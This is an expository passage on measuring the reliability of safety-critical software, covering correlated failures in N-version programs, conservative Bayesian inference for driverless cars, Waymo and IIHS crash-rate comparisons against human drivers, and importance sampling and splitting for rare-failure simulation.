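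Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They actually failed together on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large for chance to plausibly explain.

The students worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. Roughly half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the middle point listed first. All the shared faults examined in the preliminary analysis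 involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone.

Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million. Based on the counts of joint failures, at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would fail together on about 37 cases in a million, so voting would have made failures about 19 times rarer. But an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would have expected about 1 failure in a million cases and claimed an improvement of more than 600 times. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one problem and did not show that the method never works.

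Programs written by language models also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs to the 1986 specification. The 48 that passed the acceptance test were written in Pascal, Rust or Python. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on about 425 of a million cases. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 6 for Pascal, 6 for Rust and 57 for Python.

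Butler and Finelli showed that finding no joint failures in tests is weak evidence that a developer's programs are diverse enough to fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, there would be about 3 joint failures in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of finding none. A developer who then assumed independence would report a failure rate more than 300 times too low. An experiment can show that failures are not independent, but showing that they are independent enough takes as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

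### Conservative Bayesian inference

Both 1993 papers allowed for evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how the engineers designed and checked the system. Bayesian inference is the obvious way to include it. The assessor expresses their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But a full distribution assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody knows enough to do that, so the assessor has to invent some of the details. When a test produces few or no failures, the result can depend on those invented details.

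Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require the assessor to invent a full prior. Strigini, who helped state the sceptical position in 1993, was a co-author. The assessor states only what they can defend before the test, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors fit that statement, so the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

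In the main example, the human death rate, h, is 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the developer's goal, g, is a hundred times lower. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident (q = 0.9) that the car meets this goal. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, and hopes to see no deaths during the test.

The worst prior consistent with these beliefs has only two possible rates. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so help the car's case. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a car is bad enough to fail the claim but has the best chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

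q × e^(−gn) / [q × e^(−gn) + (1 − q) × e^(−hn)]

The calculation is easier in odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. Each clean mile raises the odds slightly, and n of them multiply the odds by e^((h − g)n). To get from 9 to 19, this multiplier has to reach 2.11, so

n = ln(2.11) / (h − g) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10^−8), or about 69 million miles

The classical calculation requires 275 million miles. The same formula can be applied to other starting beliefs and to the stronger claim that the car is ten times safer than human drivers.

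| Confidence, before testing, that the car is 100 times safer | Clean miles to claim it is at least as safe | Clean miles to claim it is ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 760 million |
| 95% | none | none |
| Classical test, no prior belief | 275 million | 2.7 billion |

The method can therefore require more miles than the classical test. An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly as many miles as the classical test requires.

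The row for 95% shows a weakness, because an assessor who is already 95% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is at least that confident that it is as safe as they are, and needs no test. In the 90% case, a car that killed people at the human rate would still have a 47% chance of completing the required 69 million miles without a death. This is weak evidence, and it is enough only because the assessor was nearly convinced at the start.

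Classical confidence limits the chance that a car with a higher failure rate than claimed would pass the test, whereas Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given the test results and the assessor's prior beliefs. Someone who doesn't share those beliefs has no reason to accept that probability.

Testing also cannot raise confidence in a bound stricter than the goal, because the assessor said nothing about rates below the goal. For a bound only slightly looser than the goal, the method needs more miles than the classical test.

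It works best for modest requirements. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, the same 90% starting confidence means the vehicle must drive fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure. The classical calculation requires about 3,000, which a developer could also drive.

### What one death does to the conclusion

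The advantage over the classical test disappears after a single death. Suppose the death happens just as the car completes its 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10^−15 per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail catastrophically. The worst prior now puts the 90% at this floor, where the chance of a death in 69 million miles is only about 7 in 100 million. Under this prior, a death is overwhelming evidence that the car isn't one of the very safe ones. By their theorem, the confidence that the assessor can guarantee falls from 95% to about 2 in a million.

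Restoring it to 95% would take about 1.56 billion miles in total, with no further deaths. The exact classical test, with one death allowed, needs 435 million miles. If the assessor could show that the 90% lies at the goal and not at the floor, about 500 million miles would be enough. So two-thirds of the requirement comes from an extreme possibility that the assessor had not ruled out but never said they believed.

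Zhao and colleagues argue that this caution serves public safety because it avoids optimistic assumptions that people make without noticing. They also compare how many miles each method requires to support the claim that a fleet with 43 deaths has a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The classical calculation requires 5 billion miles, and theirs requires 79 billion.

This makes the method hard to use over a long period. Any large fleet will eventually have a death, even if it is very safe. A developer relying on conservative Bayesian inference would have strong support until a death occurred and almost none afterward, though one death in 69 million miles is not surprising for a car as safe as a human driver. A better-justified prior would reduce this loss of support, but it would have to include a defensible statement about how low the failure rate might be.

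The calculation also assumes that the developer blames bad luck and leaves the car unchanged, since a repair would create a new release.

### Where the confidence before testing comes from

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a developer can present a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence includes test results, the design, the checks on the software and the record of similar products. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests basing the starting confidence on the record of similar products. The assessor asks what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved to be free of dangerous faults, and lowers that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data.

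This is difficult for learned systems because engineers cannot check a neural network against its design as they would ordinary code. Zhao and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in separate safety subsystems, such as a monitor that brings a car to a safe stop. A monitor may be simple enough to build without machine learning, in which case engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

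Such a subsystem can also make the case for redundancy stronger than it was for the 27 student programs. If engineers could show that the monitor has no relevant faults, it would not matter which inputs the learned driver failed on. If the driver makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of 10,000 situations, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has any fault, then the chance that both fail in a given situation is at most 1 in 10 million, even if a faulty monitor misses every mistake. This multiplication is easier to defend than multiplying two failure rates, because it doesn't assume that two imperfect programs fail on different inputs. The assessor's doubts about the driver and the monitor must still be unrelated. A monitor can also match its specification while the specification leaves out a danger. Finally, the monitor has to detect that something is wrong. A verified stopping procedure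 won't help if the driver fails to detect a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same cameras.

The historical evidence also has a gap, because nobody could know that earlier cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers without watching each of them for billions of miles. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to general models of how programs fail together. Justifying such a model would take more testing than would be needed for the single system it was supposed to help with. A record of moderately reliable systems can support moderate claims, but it gives much less support to 90% confidence in a rate of about 1 death in 10 billion miles.

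Many developers now rely instead on scenario-based testing, in which they put a car through a catalogue of difficult situations, such as a vehicle cutting in at night. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that completing the catalogue does not reveal how much risk remains. A car's overall probability of failure per scenario is

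f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each f is the probability of failure in one type of scenario and each w is how often that type occurs on the road. Complete coverage means that testers have tried every type. It doesn't supply the values of f or w.

If ordinary driving consists of 100 equally common types of scenario, and a car passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests of each, the 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is 3 in 100,000. This is the same bound as if it had passed 100,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary driving, so organising the tests into a catalogue of scenarios has not reduced the number needed to establish a low rate.

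A catalogue of scenarios may be better than ordinary driving for finding faults to repair, but not always. If only one type of scenario contains a fault, testers who divide their effort equally among the types will find it sooner than they would by ordinary driving when that type is rare on the road, but later when it is common. The faults they find may also have very little effect on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a thousand such faults lowers the failure rate by the same amount as repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

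Simulated tests could add to the starting confidence, but only as far as the simulator can be trusted. In an example from the same paper, the developer certifies a simulator as accurate to within 2 percentage points, which is useful for near-misses that occur in about 3% of scenarios but no help with a death rate of one in billions of miles.

In 2019 Zhao and colleagues described finding strong enough priors for driverless cars as an unsolved problem, and the 2025 paper still describes it as open. Conservative Bayesian inference answers the sceptics' objection that Bayesian assessors rely on hidden assumptions they cannot defend. Sceptics also object that nobody has enough evidence to begin with, and this objection still holds for the lowest failure rates.

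### Carrying confidence over to a new release

Developers change their software during testing, so an assessor would like to start from the confidence already gained in the old release when assessing the new one. One argument for this is that a fixed safety subsystem may keep the car's overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned software changes. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because retrained software makes different mistakes and may put the car in dangerous situations that the subsystem handles less well.

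Their 2020 paper extends the method to two unknown failure rates, one before the change and one after. The assessor again states partial beliefs, including one about how the two rates are related. For example, they might be 90% confident that the old release met its goal and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Each belief has a 10% chance of being wrong, so in the worst case they can be 80% confident that the new release meets the goal. In the example with deaths, the new release would then need about 144 million clean miles to support 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 69 million for the old one.

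The old release's failure-free miles do not improve this starting point. They raised confidence that the old car was as safe as human drivers, but in the worst case they did not raise confidence that it was a hundred times safer. If the assessor carries over only the weaker conclusion, further testing can't raise confidence in the new release under this method, because the starting belief and the claim are the same.

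The belief that the new release is no worse also needs evidence beyond a long history of improvement. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model fitted to past improvements can forecast well for years and still miss a change that makes the system much more dangerous, because the change doesn't appear in the data until the next failure. If severe failures are hundreds of millions of miles apart, the developer may replace the release several times before one occurs.

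## What the record of driverless cars in service shows

A large commercial service can eventually drive distances that no test programme could. Waymo's cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, so in under two weeks they match the 6.1 million test miles behind the company's 2020 safety paper. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, in a comment published by Waymo (2026), said that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with human crash rates. The drawback is that the public bears the risk while the evidence is being collected.

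### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must file under federal rules. It includes every crash in which anyone was allegedly injured, whoever was at fault and whether or not the injured person was in its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either.

The human benchmark comes from Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), who worked at Waymo. They divided the crashes in state police records by the miles people drove in the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.

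Waymo then makes two adjustments. One is for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which a federal study put at 32% of all injury crashes. Correcting for them means dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment to its benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

The other adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, so their average is 3. A robotaxi service that drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre should be compared with a rate of 5, because human drivers would average that on the same mix of streets. Waymo does this calculation with cells of about half a square mile. The benchmarks rose by 18% to 29% when it introduced the method in October 2024, according to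 its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

For the difference between the two rates, Waymo uses an exact interval that works like the conditional test described earlier.

### The record to June 2026

The latest update (Waymo, 2026), announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, both of which Waymo publishes. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

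| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Human rate divided by Waymo's (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 5.6 (4.8 to 6.5) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 5.5 (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 19 (7 to 94) |

The factor of 19 for serious-injury crashes is based on only 3 crashes. A service exactly ten times safer than human drivers would average 5.8 such crashes over the same distance, and would have 3 or fewer 17% of the time. So Waymo can claim a reduction of at least sevenfold, but not yet tenfold. For injury crashes of any severity, the data rule out a tenfold reduction against this benchmark.

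The correction for unreported crashes makes a moderate difference. Without it, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%.

The type of crash matters more. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. These front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

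The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's rates are fairly close, at 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human rates are 2.49 and 6.71. Any estimate of how many times safer the cars are therefore depends on the accuracy of the human figure at least as much as on the accuracy of Waymo's.

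### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, built its own benchmark. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the driverless crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. For each driverless crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

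They started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. After excluding incidents off public roads, those with a human driving, those that were not really crashes and two without a usable description, they had 736. They judged 159 of these, or 22%, to be reportable or possibly reportable. As a check, they looked at whether the police had become involved. The police had done so in 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable and 16% of those they considered unreportable, so their judgements were informative but did not reliably predict police involvement.

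Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the 159 crashes, in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
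| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin result means very little, because 2 crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with rates from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. In San Francisco the difference is barely significant, with an interval from 4% to 58%.

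IIHS and Waymo differ most in San Francisco. Part of the reason is that California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look better. The two also cover different areas. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, but Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, because the federal mileage data covered that area. Their rate of injury crashes for human drivers is 1.28 per million miles, and Waymo's benchmark is five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than a third of that gap in proportional terms. Most of the rest presumably comes from the different streets each benchmark covers.

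Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco is about 65% lower than even the less favourable figure, the IIHS rate corrected for unreported crashes but not for location. That is a factor of about three, compared with a factor of ten against Waymo's own benchmark.

For injury crashes in all four cities, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is partly luck, since they counted fewer crashes than Waymo did for both its cars and human drivers. Their figure is based on 14 Waymo crashes and leaves out another 7 with no recorded injury severity. If all 7 involved injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

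The study is a preprint, its central judgement is subjective, and it ends in 2024, before Waymo did most of its driving. Waymo also supplied the mileage. But the benchmark and the sorting of crashes were independent of the company, and the reduction is still large.

### How close the data are to a comparison of deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone, but the IIHS data suggest it may be closer to that point than its statement implies. Human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 22 per billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

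If 6 fatal crashes were expected, zero or one would be a significant reduction, but two or three would not. Waymo has recorded 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, so the result would depend on how many of those were fatal. It would also depend on the benchmark. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and human drivers are probably less likely to kill people on those roads. If human drivers would have had fewer than 3 fatal crashes on the streets where Waymo drives, even no fatal crashes by Waymo would not be a significant reduction.

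It will take much longer to show how much rarer deaths are. By the calculation used earlier, to show a fivefold reduction, a service that is actually ten times safer must drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have about 97 failures. At the IIHS rate, that is about 4.4 billion miles. Waymo drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026, and at that pace it would need another 20 years. The fleet is growing quickly, so the wait may be much shorter.

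### Insurance claims

Waymo has also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. Other people make these claims against a vehicle's owner or driver, so they are closer to a measure of fault than a count of crashes is, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on crash types, notes that the human benchmark was calibrated by zip code.

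In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In a later study of 25.3 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

The second study added a comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, whose safety features are better than average. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The reduction in injury claims is larger than the 82% reduction in injury crashes. This may be because many of the remaining crashes are the other driver's fault and so seldom lead to claims against Waymo.

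### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that Waymo made the benchmark it judges itself by. The company replies that journals have peer-reviewed the method and that anyone can download the data. The October 2024 changes came partly from comments by two outside readers, one of which led Waymo to count more of its own crashes as injury crashes. Goodall, a transport researcher quoted in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, called Waymo the best of the companies at this kind of research. The IIHS study answers the objection better because it reaches a similar conclusion with a different benchmark.

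Critics also point out that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. The Swiss Re comparison deals with old cars fairly well, since limiting it to recent models barely changed the result. Nobody can adjust well for drunk drivers, because there are no reliable figures for how many miles they drive. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are now. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but as Teoh and colleagues note, a crash rate below the human average does not make a service "safe".

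A third complaint is that robotaxis drive in easy conditions. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways for both Waymo and human drivers. But Waymo's cars do more of their driving than people do in the parts of these cities where crashes are common. They may also drive more at night, when crash rates are higher. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Waymo can't correct for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The record is good evidence about these cities and roads, but provides little evidence about winter driving or freeways.

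Finally, robotaxis are often empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, and 25 of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. So some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. But an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that deployed an airbag have also fallen by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

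### What other operators publish

Other companies' records do not allow a similar comparison, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that companies that report miles need not say whether those miles had a human driver. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage.

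Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, stopped operating in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes among its driverless cars before then, but they could not calculate a crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated rates for San Francisco, using mileage that Cruise and Waymo had given to California regulators. Cruise had about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about 1 million. Cruise crashed more often per mile, so one company's record is poor evidence about another's cars.

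For years, Tesla has published the miles driven per crash by cars using its driver-assistance software. A person supervises those cars and takes over when the software makes a mistake, so the figure measures the driver and the software together and can't be compared with Waymo's driverless rate.

Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes each company has without knowing its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files federal reports, and acknowledges that the method does not measure crash rates. If a company's cars had a tenth as many crashes of every kind, the mix would be the same.

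### Whether Waymo's own rate has fallen

Waymo's cars could be safer than human drivers without becoming safer over time. Measuring improvement means comparing Waymo with its own past, which also avoids most of the arguments about human benchmarks because it requires only data on Waymo's crashes and miles.

The published percentages are hard to use as a trend. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reported that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International gave the reduction as 73% at 22 million miles. It was 81% at 127.2 million miles and has been 82% since. But Waymo changed its method soon after the 22-million-mile figure. The benchmark for injury crashes rose by 29%, which on its own would have turned 73% into 79%. Waymo also started counting injuries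 of unknown severity and reviewed some older cases, which added 6 crashes to the earlier count of about 18. Together, the changes put the reduction at 22 million miles at roughly 72%.

Counts are better because subtracting each update's totals from the next update's gives the crashes and miles for the period between them. The figures to June 2024 are estimates from the published percentages and include the 6 extra injury crashes.

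| Period | Driverless miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To June 2024 | 22 million | about 24 | 1.1 | about 5 | 0.23 |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | 105 million | about 70 | 0.67 | about 34 | 0.32 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 million | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.21 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 | 18 | 0.36 |
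| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.28 |

The series omits the published figure of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which Waymo uses to explain statistical significance. That figure probably comes from a different count, because Waymo had only 39 such crashes by 127.2 million miles, which would leave 5 for the next 56 million.

Splitting Waymo's miles at the end of September 2025 gives two periods of similar mileage, with 94 injury crashes in the first 127.2 million miles and 89 in the next 144.2 million. The rate fell by 16%, an improvement factor of 1.2 with an interval from about 0.9 to 1.6. If the true rate had not changed, a fall at least this large would occur about 13% of the time, so the result is not significant. Airbag crashes fell by 7%, which is even weaker evidence of improvement.

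The test had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-third. If the later cars had been ten times safer than the earlier ones, they would have had about 11 injury crashes, but they had 89. Any improvement in 2025 and 2026 was therefore far less than tenfold.

#### Changes in the cities and late reports

Waymo's mix of cities changed between the two periods, which could hide an improvement. Los Angeles, where its injury rate is relatively high, grew from 20% of the miles to 29%, and Atlanta joined the data. With Atlanta left out and the other cities kept in their earlier proportions, the injury rate falls by 22% instead of 16%. A test that compares each city only with itself gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

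Nearly all of that evidence comes from San Francisco, where the count fell from 34 crashes in 38.8 million miles to 21 in 43.6 million. That 45% fall in the crash rate would be significant if San Francisco were the only city. But Waymo expanded its service there to more of the Bay Area between the two periods. Its benchmark implies that human drivers have 7.9 injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo drove in the earlier period and about 5.6 on those it drove later. Relative to the benchmark, the crash rate fell by 23% in San Francisco, which could easily be chance, and by 8% across all cities. These adjustments are rough, because Waymo may have revised the benchmark between updates, but they suggest that easier streets account for much of the apparent improvement.

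Late reports can distort the comparison in either direction. The newest quarter may be missing some injuries, which would make it look safer than it was, so the low figure for April to June 2026 is the most likely to rise. Subtracting one update from the next also counts late-reported injuries from an earlier period in the later one, which makes the later period look worse. In August 2024, for example, a revised report added injuries to a crash first reported as having none.

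#### The first 22 million miles

The evidence for an early improvement is better. Waymo had about 24 injury crashes in the 22 million miles to June 2024, and 159 in the 249 million since. The early rate was about 1.7 times the later one, with an interval from roughly 1.1 to 2.6. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

The yearly counts in the IIHS study are similar. Waymo had 6 injury crashes in 10 million miles up to the end of 2023, and 8 in the 40 million miles it drove in 2024. The crash rate fell by two-thirds, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The two results are not independent, though, because they include many of the same crashes.

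Unlike the injury rate, the rate of airbag crashes did not fall. It was about 0.23 per million miles up to June 2024 and 0.30 afterwards. Whether an airbag deployed is less open to judgement than whether someone was injured, so some of the fall in injuries may come from changes in what people claimed or how Waymo recorded it. The rate of all reportable crashes in the IIHS data fell from 1.7 per million miles to 1.2, but this fall was not statistically significant either. Waymo's cars probably improved during 2023 and 2024, perhaps by a factor of one and a half to two.

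#### Serious injuries

The published reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown with almost every update. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported 85% at 56.7 million miles, and later updates gave 90%, 92%, 94% and now 95%. These increases may not show steady progress, because since September 2025 the number of crashes has stayed at 3 while the miles have more than doubled.

Going 144.2 million miles without another serious-injury crash is encouraging, but even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a 10% chance of all 3 crashes falling in the earlier period. The count may also be incomplete. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the report before publication. If one such case from the later period turned out to be serious, it could remove what evidence of improvement there is.

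#### What pooling hides

Waymo's headline figures change very slowly because they pool the miles of every software release. If a faulty release had doubled the injury crash rate from April to June 2026, Waymo would have had about 72 injury crashes in that quarter instead of 27, but its overall reduction would have been 78% instead of 82%. A release that halved the rate would have moved the figure even less.

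In June 2026 the company said its latest results stood out for their consistency, even though its operating conditions had changed substantially. The quarterly counts partly support this, but the cumulative percentages would have looked consistent almost regardless of what happened.

The downloadable files give the date and city of each crash but not the software release, and they give miles only as running totals. Outsiders can therefore compare periods but can't tell whether a particular release made the cars safer. Waymo can do more than outsiders can, and it wrote in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that it uses the rates of frequent, low-severity events to track its long-term improvement.

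The service is now large enough to test individual releases for improvement in the rate of injury crashes. At the current rate of 0.67 per million miles, the earlier test for any improvement, with one failure allowed, would take about 7 million miles, which the whole fleet drives in less than two weeks. Showing at least a fivefold improvement would take about 144 million miles, or a little under nine months.

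Even a large reduction in serious-injury crashes would take years to detect. Waymo has had 3 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, and it would have to drive another 465 million miles without one before the improvement became statistically significant. At the pace of spring 2026, this would take more than two years, and the company would probably replace its software many times before then.

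## Finding rare failures faster by simulation and weighted sampling

Waymo may have to drive for years to show that serious crashes have become rarer, because it has to wait for them to happen. In a simulator, testers choose which situations the car encounters, so they can make dangerous ones as common as they like. Many engineers expect to get the evidence much sooner this way. Testers must then convert the results of these unusually dangerous tests into a failure rate for ordinary driving, which is difficult.

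The simplest approach is to simulate ordinary driving and count the failures. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, so if each run fails with probability p, the tester needs about 100/p runs. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, that is 100 million runs. A hundred computers that each completed ten runs a second would finish in just over a day. For a failure that happens once in a billion runs, they would need more than three years, and the tester would have to repeat the runs for each release.

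### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing difficult cases more often than they occur and weighting the results back to their real frequency. Let P(x) be how often a situation x occurs in real driving, and q(x) how often the tester uses it. A failure in situation x then counts as P(x)/q(x) of a failure, and the estimated failure rate over n tests is

(1/n) × [sum of P(x)/q(x) over the tests that failed]

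Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on 1 in every 1,000 stretches of road, and the system crashes in 1 in every 100 of these cut-ins and at no other time. Its true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000 stretches. Plain sampling would take 10 million runs to measure that rate to within 10%. The tester instead runs 20,000 tests, half of which include a cut-in.

| Situation | Share of real driving | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Crashes |
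|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 10,000 | 0 |

The 100 crashes count as 100 × 0.002, or 0.2 of a crash. Dividing by 20,000 tests gives 1 in 100,000, which is the correct rate. The standard error is still about 10%, because there are 100 crashes, but the tester needed 500 times fewer runs.

Every weight depends on P(x), which somebody has to measure or model. If close cut-ins are twice as common as the tester believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. Wiesbrock proposes a way to build P(x) for complicated settings such as railway lines. The tester specifies how often each condition occurs and how conditions affect one another, and an algorithm computes the probability of each combination.

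The tester must also include every situation in which the system could fail, since an omitted situation adds nothing to the estimate however dangerous it is. If a situation is included too rarely, a few failures there can dominate the estimate. For example, if "everything else" made up only 0.1% of the tests, its weight would be 999, and one crash there would count as much as about a million crashes in cut-ins. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce an estimate with infinite variance. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, suggests limiting the weights by drawing some of the tests from the real distribution, which here is ordinary driving. If a tenth of the tests are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10.

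### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another method, splitting, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more likely events. Suppose a collision happens once in a million runs. The tester defines six stages, such as five smaller and smaller gaps to the car in front and then the collision itself. One run in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage goes on to the next.

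The tester starts N runs, saves the state of the simulation whenever a run reaches the first stage, and records the fraction of runs that do. They then start N new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random events, and record the fraction that reach the second stage. They repeat this for the remaining stages and multiply the six fractions together. If each fraction is about 0.1, the estimated collision rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

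The variance of each fraction, divided by the fraction squared, is 0.9/(0.1 × N), or 9/N. Over six stages this adds up to about 54/N. A standard error of 10% corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, so each stage needs N = 5,400 runs, or 32,400 in total. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same precision. The actual reduction is smaller, because many of the later runs descend from the same few early ones and so are not independent.

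Splitting works well when failures build up gradually, as when a car brakes too late and closes in on the one ahead. When a perception system suddenly mistakes a white lorry for open sky, there may be no useful intermediate stages to define.

### Accelerated driving tests

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic. This is harder than the cut-in example because the surrounding cars make a choice every tenth of a second. The weight of a test is the product of P/q over all those choices, so changing the probabilities of many choices makes the weights very uneven.

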